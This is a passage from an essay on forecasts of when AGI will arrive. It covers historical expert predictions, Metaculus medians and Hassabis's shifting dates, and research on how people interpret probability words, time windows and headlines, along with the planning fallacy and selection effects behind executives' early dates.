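So the cluster survived the correction, although the claim that experts and non-experts look identical did not. Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favoured 10 to 25 years, within the limits of very sparse data. (The percentages fit groups of about 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 13% for "others" is probably one person.)

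The similarity between failed predictions and the rest is weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction from 1990 could only have failed by 2012 if its horizon was under 22 years, so the failed predictions were bound to include few long horizons. The cluster of predictions around twenty years also has more than one explanation. Armstrong and Sotala describe a popular one, that twenty years is near enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their career. But people who sincerely believed in a constant chance of about 3.5% a year would also say "twenty years" in every decade.

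AI Impacts tested for this drift in its edited set of 65 predictions. The correlation between the year of a prediction and its horizon was 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean that horizons fell in a perfectly straight line as the years passed. This counts against the idea of a field working through a shared list, and a constant chance fits better. But the test is crude, because the predictors were mostly different people who disagreed by decades, and they made most of the predictions within twenty years of one another, which left little time for any drift to show.

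The earliest predictions do look different. All six from before 1980 had horizons below the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance 1.6% of the time. We would expect this if people started out underestimating the problem and then learned from failure, but also if only optimists published dates in the 1960s.

Another theory is that people predict AI will arrive towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, called this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the law held, older people should also give shorter horizons, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and horizon (−0.017).

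The speaker's field and the setting affect the predicted date more than the speaker's age does. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date from AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. People who volunteered a public prediction also tended to give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, although AI Impacts calls this a rough estimate and about half of the surveys showed no clear difference. Short horizons may therefore appear in newspapers only because people with early, exciting dates are more likely to announce them.

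All of this evidence comes from a narrow set of predictions. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews from 2011–2012. The people who gathered the predictions had links to that circle of futurists, and he thinks a search through the machine-learning community might have found quite different dates.

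### The pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the prediction took 40 years to come true instead of ten, a lateness ratio of 4. According to histories that Muehlhauser cites, the first AI researchers believed that finding the essence of great chess would mean finding the core of human thought. Deep Blue won with methods that were of little use for anything else, so that belief was also wrong, and Simon's short horizon came from a mistaken picture of the problem.

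Simon's most famous prediction is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. The prediction failed on either date, since machines could not do all human work by 1980 or 1985. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. This defence is only partly convincing, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them, and Simon made no exceptions when he described what machines could do *technologically*.

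Marvin Minsky, another founder, was vaguer. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that prediction had failed by 1997 at the latest.

A third Minsky prediction is the most extreme and may be fake. In 1970, *Life* magazine's Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".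 Minsky later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years". The earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of Minsky supporting that range is from 1981, so it is unclear what he thought in 1970.

McCarthy's explanation is more useful than his range. In 1977 he said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and five hundred years, a hundredfold range. This is close to saying that the chance of AI arriving is unknown, because the insights have to come first and nobody knows how long they will take.

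I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Turing, gave enough dates for us to follow one person over time:

| Year | Good's event | Date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979, with a range of roughly 1972 to 1989 | 20 years |
| 1962 | A machine that sets off an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 years |
| 1970 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | About 1994, give or take ten years | 24 years |

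Between 1962 and 1970, his predicted date moved sixteen years later, so his horizon grew by eight years. This fits the pattern of a scientist who doesn't know how hard the problem is. However, this is only one pair of predictions, and they don't describe quite the same event.

Most of his contemporaries didn't revise their dates in public. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a prospect for the next few decades, and the collection contains only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992. The researchers had learned that the problem was hard. A dataset of public predictions can't show that kind of learning, because people who lose confidence in their dates stop giving them.

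Forecasters may give a distant date because they understand the obstacles. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, discussed simulating the brain at the level of its neurons. He called the work important but didn't expect spectacular results "within the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He explained that the simulated networks had a few thousand neurons at most, while the brain had billions, and that even with enough parts nobody would know how to connect them. Funding for neural networks had dwindled to almost nothing within a decade. Shannon's horizon was longer than Simon's for chess because Shannon understood more about what was missing.

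### Computer Go and the fire alarm

Experts sometimes say that something is far away, and it happens almost immediately. The standard example in AI is the board game Go. Experts reportedly said a winning program was about ten years away shortly before Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The discussion of Yudkowsky's essay contains only weak evidence for this story. One reader remembers a prediction of "10+ years" from a few years before 2015 but doesn't say who made it.

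Even if the story is accurate, it doesn't prove that the experts reasoned badly. If the chance of success in each remaining year is constant and the median wait is ten years, there is a 13% chance of success within two years. Another reader pointed out that if advances arrive at random, Go won't look any closer to being solved until it is solved. The early success would be stronger evidence against an expert who had claimed to know which steps remained and how long each would take.

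Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks big developments normally still seem far off shortly before they arrive. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks people who say "fifty years" are usually expressing "I don't see how to do the thing", which feels the same fifty years before success as two years before it. He doesn't claim that success is always near when people say this, and some people who said "decades" about flight were right.

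Yudkowsky, like Munroe in the cartoon, takes a long horizon as a sign that the speaker doesn't know how to achieve what they're predicting. But Munroe implies that it will never come, while Yudkowsky implies that it could come at any time.

He also thinks experts misjudge dates in two ways. First, they estimate how long a problem would take with today's tools, but tools improve. In 2017, one graduate student could do in a week roughly what the whole neural-network community could barely do five years earlier. Second, they rely on their own knowledge, but the date depends on what the best-informed people know. Three months before the first chain reaction, Fermi could see how to produce one, while a physicist outside the project might still have said it was fifty years away.

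Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, who were agreeing that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One predicted that programs would not reach 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs scored 50–60% at the time, and within months a paper reported up to 70%. That was still below the predicted limit, but probably much closer to it than the speaker had expected. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should find the two-year question easy.

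The essay's title comes from a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley. When smoke filled a room, students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. A fire alarm solves this problem because it lets everyone leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky argues that AGI will have no equivalent, because people can explain away every sign that it is close. AlphaGo might have been such a sign, or it might only have shown that Go was easier than people thought. Nobody knows which, because we can't watch a thousand Earths and measure how long AGI takes to arrive after a computer wins at Go.

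Yudkowsky's argument against waiting for a clear signal is stronger than his evidence about long horizons. Wright and Fermi are famous because success came quickly, and Yudkowsky doesn't count the people who said "fifty years" and then waited fifty years. Fermi's 90% confidence also left a 10% chance that he was wrong. Wright's remark is harder to defend as a forecast. With a constant hazard rate and a median of fifty years, the chance of success within two years is under 3%. If cases like Wright's turned out to be common, we would have to stop treating "fifty years" as an estimate.

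In the essay, Yudkowsky predicted that it would not become respectable to say AGI might be ten years off until AGI was very near and the signs were blatant. In 2026, senior researchers say two or three years in newspaper interviews. Either AGI is now very near, or he overestimated how embarrassing it is to give an early date.

### Hassabis's horizon shrinks

Demis Hassabis, who was in the room when Yudkowsky questioned the panel, is one of those researchers. He handed over day-to-day management of Google DeepMind in August 2026 and is now its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. The dates below come from Tom's Guide, NDTV and *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report by the Chinese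 news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻).

| When Hassabis spoke | What he said about AGI | What that means on the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Could still be five to ten years away | December 2030 to December 2035 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By April 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2029 or 2030 | 2029 to 2030 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take a year | About June 2029 to June 2031 |
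| October 2026 | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

The middle of Hassabis's range for AGI's arrival fell from seven and a half years away to two and a half in ten months. The passage of time accounts for only ten months of that five-year drop. So he either learned something that made AGI look much nearer or changed how he talks about it.

There is some evidence for both. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress in AI agents, systems that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. He also has access to unpublished work, as Fermi did in the months before the chain reaction. But he has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. He told The Wall Street Journal that he was "updating nearer and nearer", although the June range ends slightly later than the May range.

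Hassabis's statements also contradict Munroe's translation of "five years", which is that the interesting problems are already solved. In April, when Hassabis thought AGI very likely within five years, he listed several research problems that remained: systems that keep learning after training, better memory, and more reliable reasoning. He thought researchers would solve them soon.

### Metaculus dates move later

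On Metaculus, the dates have been moving in the opposite direction. One question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), asks about a less demanding system than most definitions of AGI describe. It has attracted over 1,500 forecasters. These are the community's forecasts on four days:

| Day | Median date | Middle half of the distribution | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
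| 30 December 2024 | 14 October 2026 | September 2025 to May 2029 | 21 months |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | 20 months |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | 24 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | | 25 months |

In 19 months the median date moved 22 months later, so the event stayed about two years away. Forecasters with a wide distribution should move their median later whenever time passes without the event, even if they haven't lost confidence in AI. We can estimate how large that shift should be.

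In December 2024 the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance of arrival by 1 September 2025, and that date passed without it. If forecasters had learned nothing else, they should have ruled out the first quarter of the distribution and taken the median of the rest, which rough interpolation puts around the end of 2027. The actual median was April 2027. The same calculation from August 2025 to June 2026 gives spring 2029, and Metaculus showed June 2028. In both periods the median moved later by less than the passage of time alone would justify, which suggests that forecasters saw news that pointed to an earlier arrival. The estimate is approximate because people join and leave the question and the site combines many separate forecasts.

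Under the question's wording, the system must also be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so some of the wait may be for someone to run the tests. A capable enough AI could exist for months before anyone does.

Metaculus has a harder question too. In a copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) from February 2025, the median was April 2030, and half of the distribution lay between October 2026 and April 2038. By 26 July 2026 the median was October 2032. That is two and a half years later after about a year and a half, so the median wait grew from about five years to just over six. (The February copy may show an older forecast, in which case the date moved more slowly.)

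In December 2024, the more distant event had the wider range, about eleven and a half years compared with less than four for the weaker system. But both ranges were roughly twice as long as the median wait, so relative to the wait, the forecasters were about equally uncertain about both.

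## How listeners turn the words into dates and odds

Listeners often hear different odds from the ones a speaker meant. In March 1951, a US intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had worked on the report, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65%, which startled the chairman, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their figures ran from about 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the wording. In his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled that this disagreement within the board troubled him perhaps more than the misunderstanding with its readers.

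Kent and a colleague tried to fix the vocabulary. They began with eleven phrases, decided that the distinctions were sharper than the evidence could justify, and cut the list to five:

| Phrase | Chance that the event happens |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
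| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and he listed "conceivable", "could", "may", "might" and "perhaps" as synonyms. By his rules, OpenAI gave no odds when it wrote "conceivable that within the next ten years".

Readers attach odds to these words anyway. The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* lists the figures that intelligence analysts and policy readers most often gave for each expression. Both groups most often answered 50% for "could", but only 60% of the analysts and 56% of the policy readers came within ten points of that. For "serious possibility", the most common answer was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy readers, and only about half of each group came close to their group's figure. If a speaker gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving next year and says "it could come next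 year", a reader who takes "could" to mean 50% will overestimate the speaker's odds fivefold.

### Printing the numbers beside the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also publishes a table of what its probability words mean. In it, "likely" means more than 66% and "very likely" means more than 90%. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes one experiment in which David Budescu and colleagues tested whether the table helps. People read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the range of probabilities the authors meant. One group could click on a link to the table, and the other saw the official numbers in brackets. People's ranges overlapped with the official ones by an average of 18.5% with the link and 33.6% with the brackets. Participants opened the link only about one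 time in eight.

In a separate study by Budescu's team, people's best estimates fell inside the official range 21% of the time with no table, 19% with a table and 30% with brackets. On average, they read "likely" as 54%, well below the IPCC's minimum. Their interpretations also varied with their ideology and beliefs about climate change. If the same applies to AI, an enthusiast and a sceptic could take different odds from the same sentence.

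Wintle and colleagues suspected that the IPCC's table was part of the problem because its categories overlap. An event with a 95% chance, for example, is both "likely" and "very likely". They ran a similar test on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, using the official scale for US intelligence reports, which has no overlaps. Participants read eight statements from real reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate for each probability phrase. The researchers measured agreement by dividing the overlap between a person's range and the official one by the total span of the two. If someone thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they span, so the agreement is 53%.

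| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimate inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| A link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Numbers on hovering the mouse | 40% | 65% |
| Numbers in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people given a link to the definitions clicked on it, so an AI forecaster who defines "likely" on a separate page should expect most readers to use their own definition. Even when people could see the numerical range, nearly a fifth of their best estimates fell outside it.

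People also disagreed more about "unlikely" than about "likely". A sceptic who says AGI is "unlikely by 2030" may therefore convey the odds less clearly than an optimist who calls it "likely".

Training doesn't remove differences in how people interpret these words. In a 2025 study of avalanche forecasts, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one put it at 8%. The study suggests that some forecasters may consider even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche high. People who warn of AI catastrophes may use words the same way, because a 10% chance of disaster is also alarming.

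### What people hear in "the next ten years"

All of those results concern probability words. The closest evidence on time phrases comes from forecasts of volcanic eruptions and earthquakes. Doyle, Johnston and colleagues (2011) surveyed 179 people, 92 of them scientists and most of the others from fields such as emergency management. In one question, participants read that volcanologists gave a 68–88% chance of an explosive eruption, either "in the next 10 years" (half of the participants) or "within the next 10 years" (the other half). They then rated how likely an eruption was in particular years, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (virtually certain).

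| Wording | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Within" | 4.71 | 4.79 | 4.85 | 4.90 | 4.89 | 4.55 |
| "In" | 4.60 | 4.76 | 4.92 | 5.12 | 5.12 | 4.77 |

Both groups leaned towards the end of the window. With "in", 23 people rated year 10 as likelier than year 1, 6 rated it as less likely and 45 saw no difference. With "within", the split was 16, 8 and 48. Doyle and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between year 1 and year 10 only for "in", and they concluded that "within" makes people spread the risk more evenly. The evidence for that is weak. The results were preliminary, and although 31% of people favoured year 10 with "in" and 22% with "within", a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

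*Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions*, a later study by Doyle, McClure and colleagues, tested time windows shorter than a week. Participants again judged an eruption more likely towards the end of the window, and using the word "within" did not reduce this tendency. Scientists and non-scientists did not differ significantly.

The 2011 ratings contain a larger error, which the paper doesn't discuss. If the annual risk is constant, a 68–88% chance over ten years is about 11–19% a year. Participants used a scale from an IPCC table in which 10–33% counts as "unlikely". Yet 65% of the "within" group and 58% of the "in" group rated an eruption in year 1 as "likely" or higher. Many seem to have applied the ten-year probability to a single year. A related experiment on volcanic evacuations, *Uncertainty and decision making*, also found that many people misunderstood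 how a probability relates to its time window. In two scenarios, more people chose to evacuate in the version with the lower risk.

So a listener who hears "70% within ten years" can go wrong in two ways. Some will think that AGI is likely next year, and others will think that they have most of a decade to prepare. The second group can be right, depending on how the speaker spreads the probability over the ten years. Doyle's team assumed that an eruption was equally likely in every year, but an AI system that needs eight years of known work is more likely to arrive near the end. The invented forecaster in the first section, however, would say "76% within ten years" but put 55% on the first four years, so a listener who prepared for the later years would probably be too late.

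Adding a second, nearer time window to a forecast can help people see the near-term risk. In *Interpretations of aftershock advice and probabilities after the 2013 Cook Strait earthquakes*, Doyle, McClure and colleagues (2020) tested forecasts with an added "anchoring" time statement by surveying around 200 people who had been in the south Wellington area of New Zealand. Lead author Emma Hudson-Doyle told the NZ Herald that people "discount" the risk in the nearest times and put off getting ready. The newspaper reported that the extra window helped them see the risk for "today" or "tomorrow". An AI forecaster could do the same by saying "10% by the end of next year and 50% by 2033".

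People also respond differently to a calendar date than to a length of time, which Read and colleagues (2005) called the date/delay effect. When choosing between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later, people were more willing to wait if they saw the date of the later payment rather than the length of the wait. The finding is about how much people value a future event, not how likely they think it is. By analogy, "by October 2036" might make AGI feel closer than "within ten years" does, even to a listener who gives both the same odds.

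### Why "can" sounds like "probably"

Many timeline statements use "can" or "could", and speakers tend to choose these words for extreme outcomes. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) showed people how much a product's performance varied and asked them to write natural sentences about it. For a laptop battery that lasts between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that it *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5. They often wrote "will last at least" or "will last about", and "can last up to". The result held in four experiments, for both good and bad outcomes.

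In a fifth experiment, people took even the "can" statements to imply that an outcome was probable. A speaker might say a battery "can" last 3.5 hours because only one in twenty does, while the buyer expects theirs to last that long.

*It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle, 2018) reports the same pattern in five experiments on forecasts of global warming, sea level and other climate-related issues. Participants used "can" for the highest values on a graph regardless of their probability, but they believed outcomes that "can" happen had a substantial chance of happening. The result held in Norwegian and English, and with "could", "may" and "possible".

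These experiments were about amounts, so applying their results to dates is an inference. In AI, the remarkable outcome is usually an early arrival. If speakers treat dates like battery lives, someone who says "AGI could arrive by 2028" is giving the early end of the range they expect, and listeners mistake it for the middle.

Bad news may make this worse. *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, by Filkukova and Teigen, describes another five experiments, on cosmetics, drugs and other products. People thought side effects that "can" happen were more common than the intended benefits. If AI predictions follow the same pattern, "AI could take your job by 2028" would sound more likely than "AI could cure your illness by 2028", even if the speaker gave both the same odds.

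### Limits and ranges carry a hint

Whether a speaker gives a lower or an upper limit also affects whether listeners think of an amount as large or small. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews experiments on phrases such as "more than" and "less than". If a lecture drew between 100 and 150 students, "more than 100" suggests that attendance was high, while "less than 150" suggests that it was low. Experts who both give lower limits, or both give upper limits, seem to agree more than experts who give opposite kinds, even when the latter's estimates are compatible.

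The words around a percentage also affect how people interpret it. In one experiment, people who read that a glacier had an "over 30%" chance of shrinking to half its size mostly gave reasons why it would melt. Those who read "under 50%" mostly gave reasons why the melting would slow down, even though a 40% chance fits both descriptions.

By analogy, a researcher who expects AGI in five to ten years could truthfully say it is "less than ten years away", which sounds like a warning, or "more than five years away", which sounds like reassurance.

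Listeners also expect the true value to be fairly close to the stated limit. Someone who hears that temperatures will rise by "at least 1.5 degrees" assumes a figure such as 1.7, because a speaker who expected 4 would have chosen a higher minimum. The same reasoning would lead a listener to infer from "within ten years" that the speaker expects AGI to take most of a decade, since a speaker who expected it in two years could have said "within three".

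A range gives both limits, but people misread ranges too. They often think every value inside a range is equally likely. They also mostly judge a prediction correct if the outcome falls inside the range and wrong if it falls just outside, even if the forecaster had only moderate confidence in the range. If a speaker says "three to five years" and means a 50% interval, half of such predictions should miss, but listeners will probably treat each miss as a mistake.

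Speakers are also careless about confidence. In one study, software developers estimated how long tasks would take. Some gave ranges they were 90% sure of, and others gave 75% or 50% ranges. A 90% range should be much wider than a 50% one, but the ranges were equally wide in all three groups. An AI researcher's "three to five years" may likewise not correspond to any particular level of confidence.

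### From the statement to the headline

Most people see timeline statements in the news, after a headline writer has reworded them. OpenAI used the word "conceivable" in a written statement in May 2023, and the CBS News headline was *AI could be smarter than "experts" in 10 years, OpenAI CEO says*.

- "Conceivable" became "could". Kent would have accepted the swap, but readers often take "could" to mean about 50%.
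- "Within the next ten years" became "in 10 years", so a deadline now looks like a date.
- "Most domains" and the comparison with a giant corporation's output disappeared, which made the event vaguer and easier to achieve.
- Three authors became one chief executive.

No single change is outrageous, but together they turn a very tentative remark into a forecast for about 2033.

In April 2024, the Irish Times quoted Elon Musk's "guess" of "probably around the end of next year" in an article headlined *Elon Musk predicts AI will overtake human intelligence next year*. The headline presented the guess as a prediction, replaced "probably" with "will", and left out "around the end of". Someone who read only the headline would have thought Musk was nearly certain it would happen in 2025.

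Headline writers can also change the date. When Demis Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI could be two to three years away, the Tom's Guide headline had human-level AI arriving "by 2028", which covers only the first few months of that range. The Free Press Journal used "within three years", which gives only the upper limit. Exame's Portuguese headline kept both limits. A reader who saw the first two headlines might think Hassabis had changed his mind.

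These cases show how qualifiers disappear, but we can't infer from them how often they do. CBS News and Tom's Guide both kept a "could". However, if listeners hear "could" as "probably", keeping the word does more to protect the speaker than to inform the reader.

### Whether a number is better

The best reason to use numbers is that people misread them less than words. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, printing the range beside the phrase doubled the overlap. Some phrases are almost useless without a range. Teigen cites a study in which readers translated "not certain" as anything from 5% to 70%. Listeners also tend to prefer numbers, although speakers prefer words.

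Two phrases that imply similar odds can also lead people to different decisions. In an experiment that Teigen describes, people advised a patient on a controversial migraine treatment. Nearly everyone recommended it after reading that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did after reading that this was "quite uncertain". People take both phrases to mean about 30–35%. Of those who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment. An AI company that speaks of "some possibility" of AGI by 2030 and a critic who calls it "quite uncertain" might therefore have the same odds in mind but leave their audiences with opposite impressions.

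The main objection is that a number can make speakers seem to know more than they do. Teigen notes that people associate numbers with measurement and calculation, so "37% by 2030" sounds like the output of a model even if the speaker made it up. Kent had the same worry when he abandoned his eleven phrases. Budescu and Thomas Wallsten proposed that an estimate should be only as precise as the knowledge behind it. On that principle, somebody who has no idea when AGI will arrive might be more honest saying "could" than giving a number.

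But numbers can also be vague. A forecaster who says "somewhere between 20% and 60%" admits to knowing very little, but still rules out 5%. A Canadian intelligence unit tried adding figures such as "1/10" to its verbal judgments between 2004 and 2011. Staff resisted at first because they feared readers would think the figures had been calculated scientifically, but they got used to the practice. The head of the trial reported that the numbers drew more attention to the judgments and made the uncertainty more transparent.

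The order of the word and the number may matter too. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word came first, people tended to pick outcomes at the far end of the possible range or beyond it, as they did when they saw the word alone. When the number came first, their answers fell about evenly on either side of the correct one. An executive with no model could therefore put the numbers first and say, "About 10% by the end of 2027 and 50% by 2033, but that's a guess."

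## Why executives name near dates

When an executive says "next year", the date could be a forecast they believe, but it could also be an internal target, a message to customers or investors, or a warning meant to make people act. These all sound alike in a headline, but missing the date means something different in each case.

### Belief, target, sales message or warning

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who worked for Google at the time, said about a decade ago that "we should stop training radiologists now". Gary Marcus recalls in *Promises are cheap* that Hinton thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Hinton probably believed this. Someone who only wanted attention could have made the prediction without the advice, and hospitals that followed the advice could have ended up short of doctors if he was wrong. The number of radiologists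 has kept growing, and some places don't have enough.

Tesla gave investors a target when it described its self-driving technology as available "aspirationally by the end of the year". Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense* quotes the phrase from a court ruling. A manager can sensibly set a target that the team will probably miss, because the team may work more slowly under an easier one. The target misleads nobody if everyone on the team knows that the chance of meeting it is 20%, but the public usually hears the date without that probability.

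Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has said AI could automate most white-collar work within 18 months (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*). Microsoft sells AI tools to offices, and customers who believe his prediction have a reason to buy them now. He may well believe it too, but it serves as a sales message whether or not he does.

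Altman's example is a warning. In June 2025 he said that entry-level jobs were at serious risk. In May 2026 he said he had been "pretty wrong" and had expected AI to eliminate more of these jobs by then. He defended having spoken up, because he saw a real risk that people should discuss, and he added that it might still happen. On this view, a warning can be worth giving at odds well below 50%. It can also make itself false: if employers had protected junior jobs because of Altman's warning, he would look wrong because he had succeeded. (There is no sign that this happened.)

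One sentence can serve several of these purposes. An executive who warns that AI will soon replace junior staff is also telling employers that AI can do junior staff's work.

### The planning fallacy

Even a sincere date tends to be too early when people predict their own work. The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that your own project will go as planned, even though you know that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) studied 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing their honours theses. Each student predicted when they would hand in their thesis, and then gave a best-case date and a worst-case date. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

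| Prediction | Average predicted time | Average actual time | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 55.5 days | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 days | 55.5 days | 48.7% |

The students' average time was about 1.6 times their average best guess, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer.

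The students might have been trying to impress the interviewer. To check this, Buehler and his colleagues asked 104 other students about tasks they meant to finish in the coming week, and told some of them that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest. Students predicted that their school projects would take 5.8 days on average, but the projects took 10.7. They were 74% sure of meeting their dates, and finished 37% of the projects on time. People often miss their dates even when they have nothing to sell, so a missed date is weak evidence that the speaker was lying.

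In a third experiment, students spoke their thoughts aloud while they predicted when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the work, 3% about problems that might come up, and 1% about past problems.

Someone who predicts a date by going through the steps of a plan imagines each one going right. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of finishing on time, and a delay in one doesn't change the chance of a delay in another. The chance that all ten finish on time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The whole plan still looks safe because each step does. The list of steps also leaves out other delays, such as an illness or a broken computer.

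Remembering past delays doesn't correct the mistake, because people explain them away. The students blamed their own late work on outside circumstances that were temporary and specific to that project. If a visit from the in-laws caused last year's delay, that delay seems to have no bearing on this year. In the think-aloud experiment, the students who mentioned past experiences were not significantly more accurate. But in a fourth experiment, the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect relevant past experiences with their predictions. *Backward planning*, a later paper, lists studies that found the same optimism in personal, academic and work-related tasks.

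An AI developer might plan to build a data centre, train a larger model and turn it into an agent. Each step can run late, and if the project also needs an idea that nobody has had yet, the plan won't include time for it. An executive can therefore know the work in detail and still give a date that is much too early. In the fifth experiment, people who predicted when someone else would finish gave dates that were too late, so the industry's critics may be too pessimistic for equally ordinary reasons.

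A company might work faster to meet a date it has announced, which could give executives a reason to announce an early one. Among 62 students whose school projects had outside deadlines, finishing times followed the deadlines closely (a correlation of 0.82), while the students' predictions barely did (0.23). The students expected to finish in 5.9 days, had 12.9 days, and took 11.0. This doesn't prove that deadlines make people work faster, because teachers may simply allow more time for longer projects. An executive can also postpone a date the company set for itself, which a student usually can't do with a teacher's deadline.

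In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to be complete in early 1963, but it opened in 1973, in a scaled-down version. Buehler and colleagues point out that promoters of such large projects may also give early dates deliberately, to win political approval. AI executives who need money for data centres have a similar incentive, though they can be sincerely optimistic as well.

### Who speaks in public

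Near dates can dominate the news even if nobody is biased or dishonest. Suppose 100 company heads each have an honest estimate of when AGI will arrive, and their estimates are spread evenly from 2027 to 2066. A poll of all 100 would give a median of about 2046, but if only the ten with the earliest dates want to talk about them, newspaper readers will see no date later than 2030.

This selection effect could explain the gap of roughly ten years that AI Impacts found between public predictions and surveys of similar people. The estimate rests on seven comparisons. The survey median was later in three of them, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and two years earlier in one. In the other three, the survey respondents were a mix of groups, so AI Impacts could only compare the survey median with a range, and it fell within that range.

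The evidence is weak both for and against a gap. The 23-year gap depends on a very small comparison group. But the ranges in the three "no difference" cases were 11, 29 and 32 years wide, and a ten-year gap could easily go undetected in the wider two. The public statements can also give later years than the speakers' medians, so the comparison may understate the gap. None of this evidence is specifically about executives.

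Executives are probably selected for short timelines in more ways than researchers are. A person who thinks useful AI is fifty years away is unlikely to found an AI company, and would struggle to raise money for one. Marcus also blames editors, who he thinks love the story that everything is about to change. Some sceptical executives do get published, at least on jobs. David Solomon, the head of the bank Goldman Sachs, has argued since at least late 2025 that fears of mass unemployment are overblown, and The New York Times published his case.

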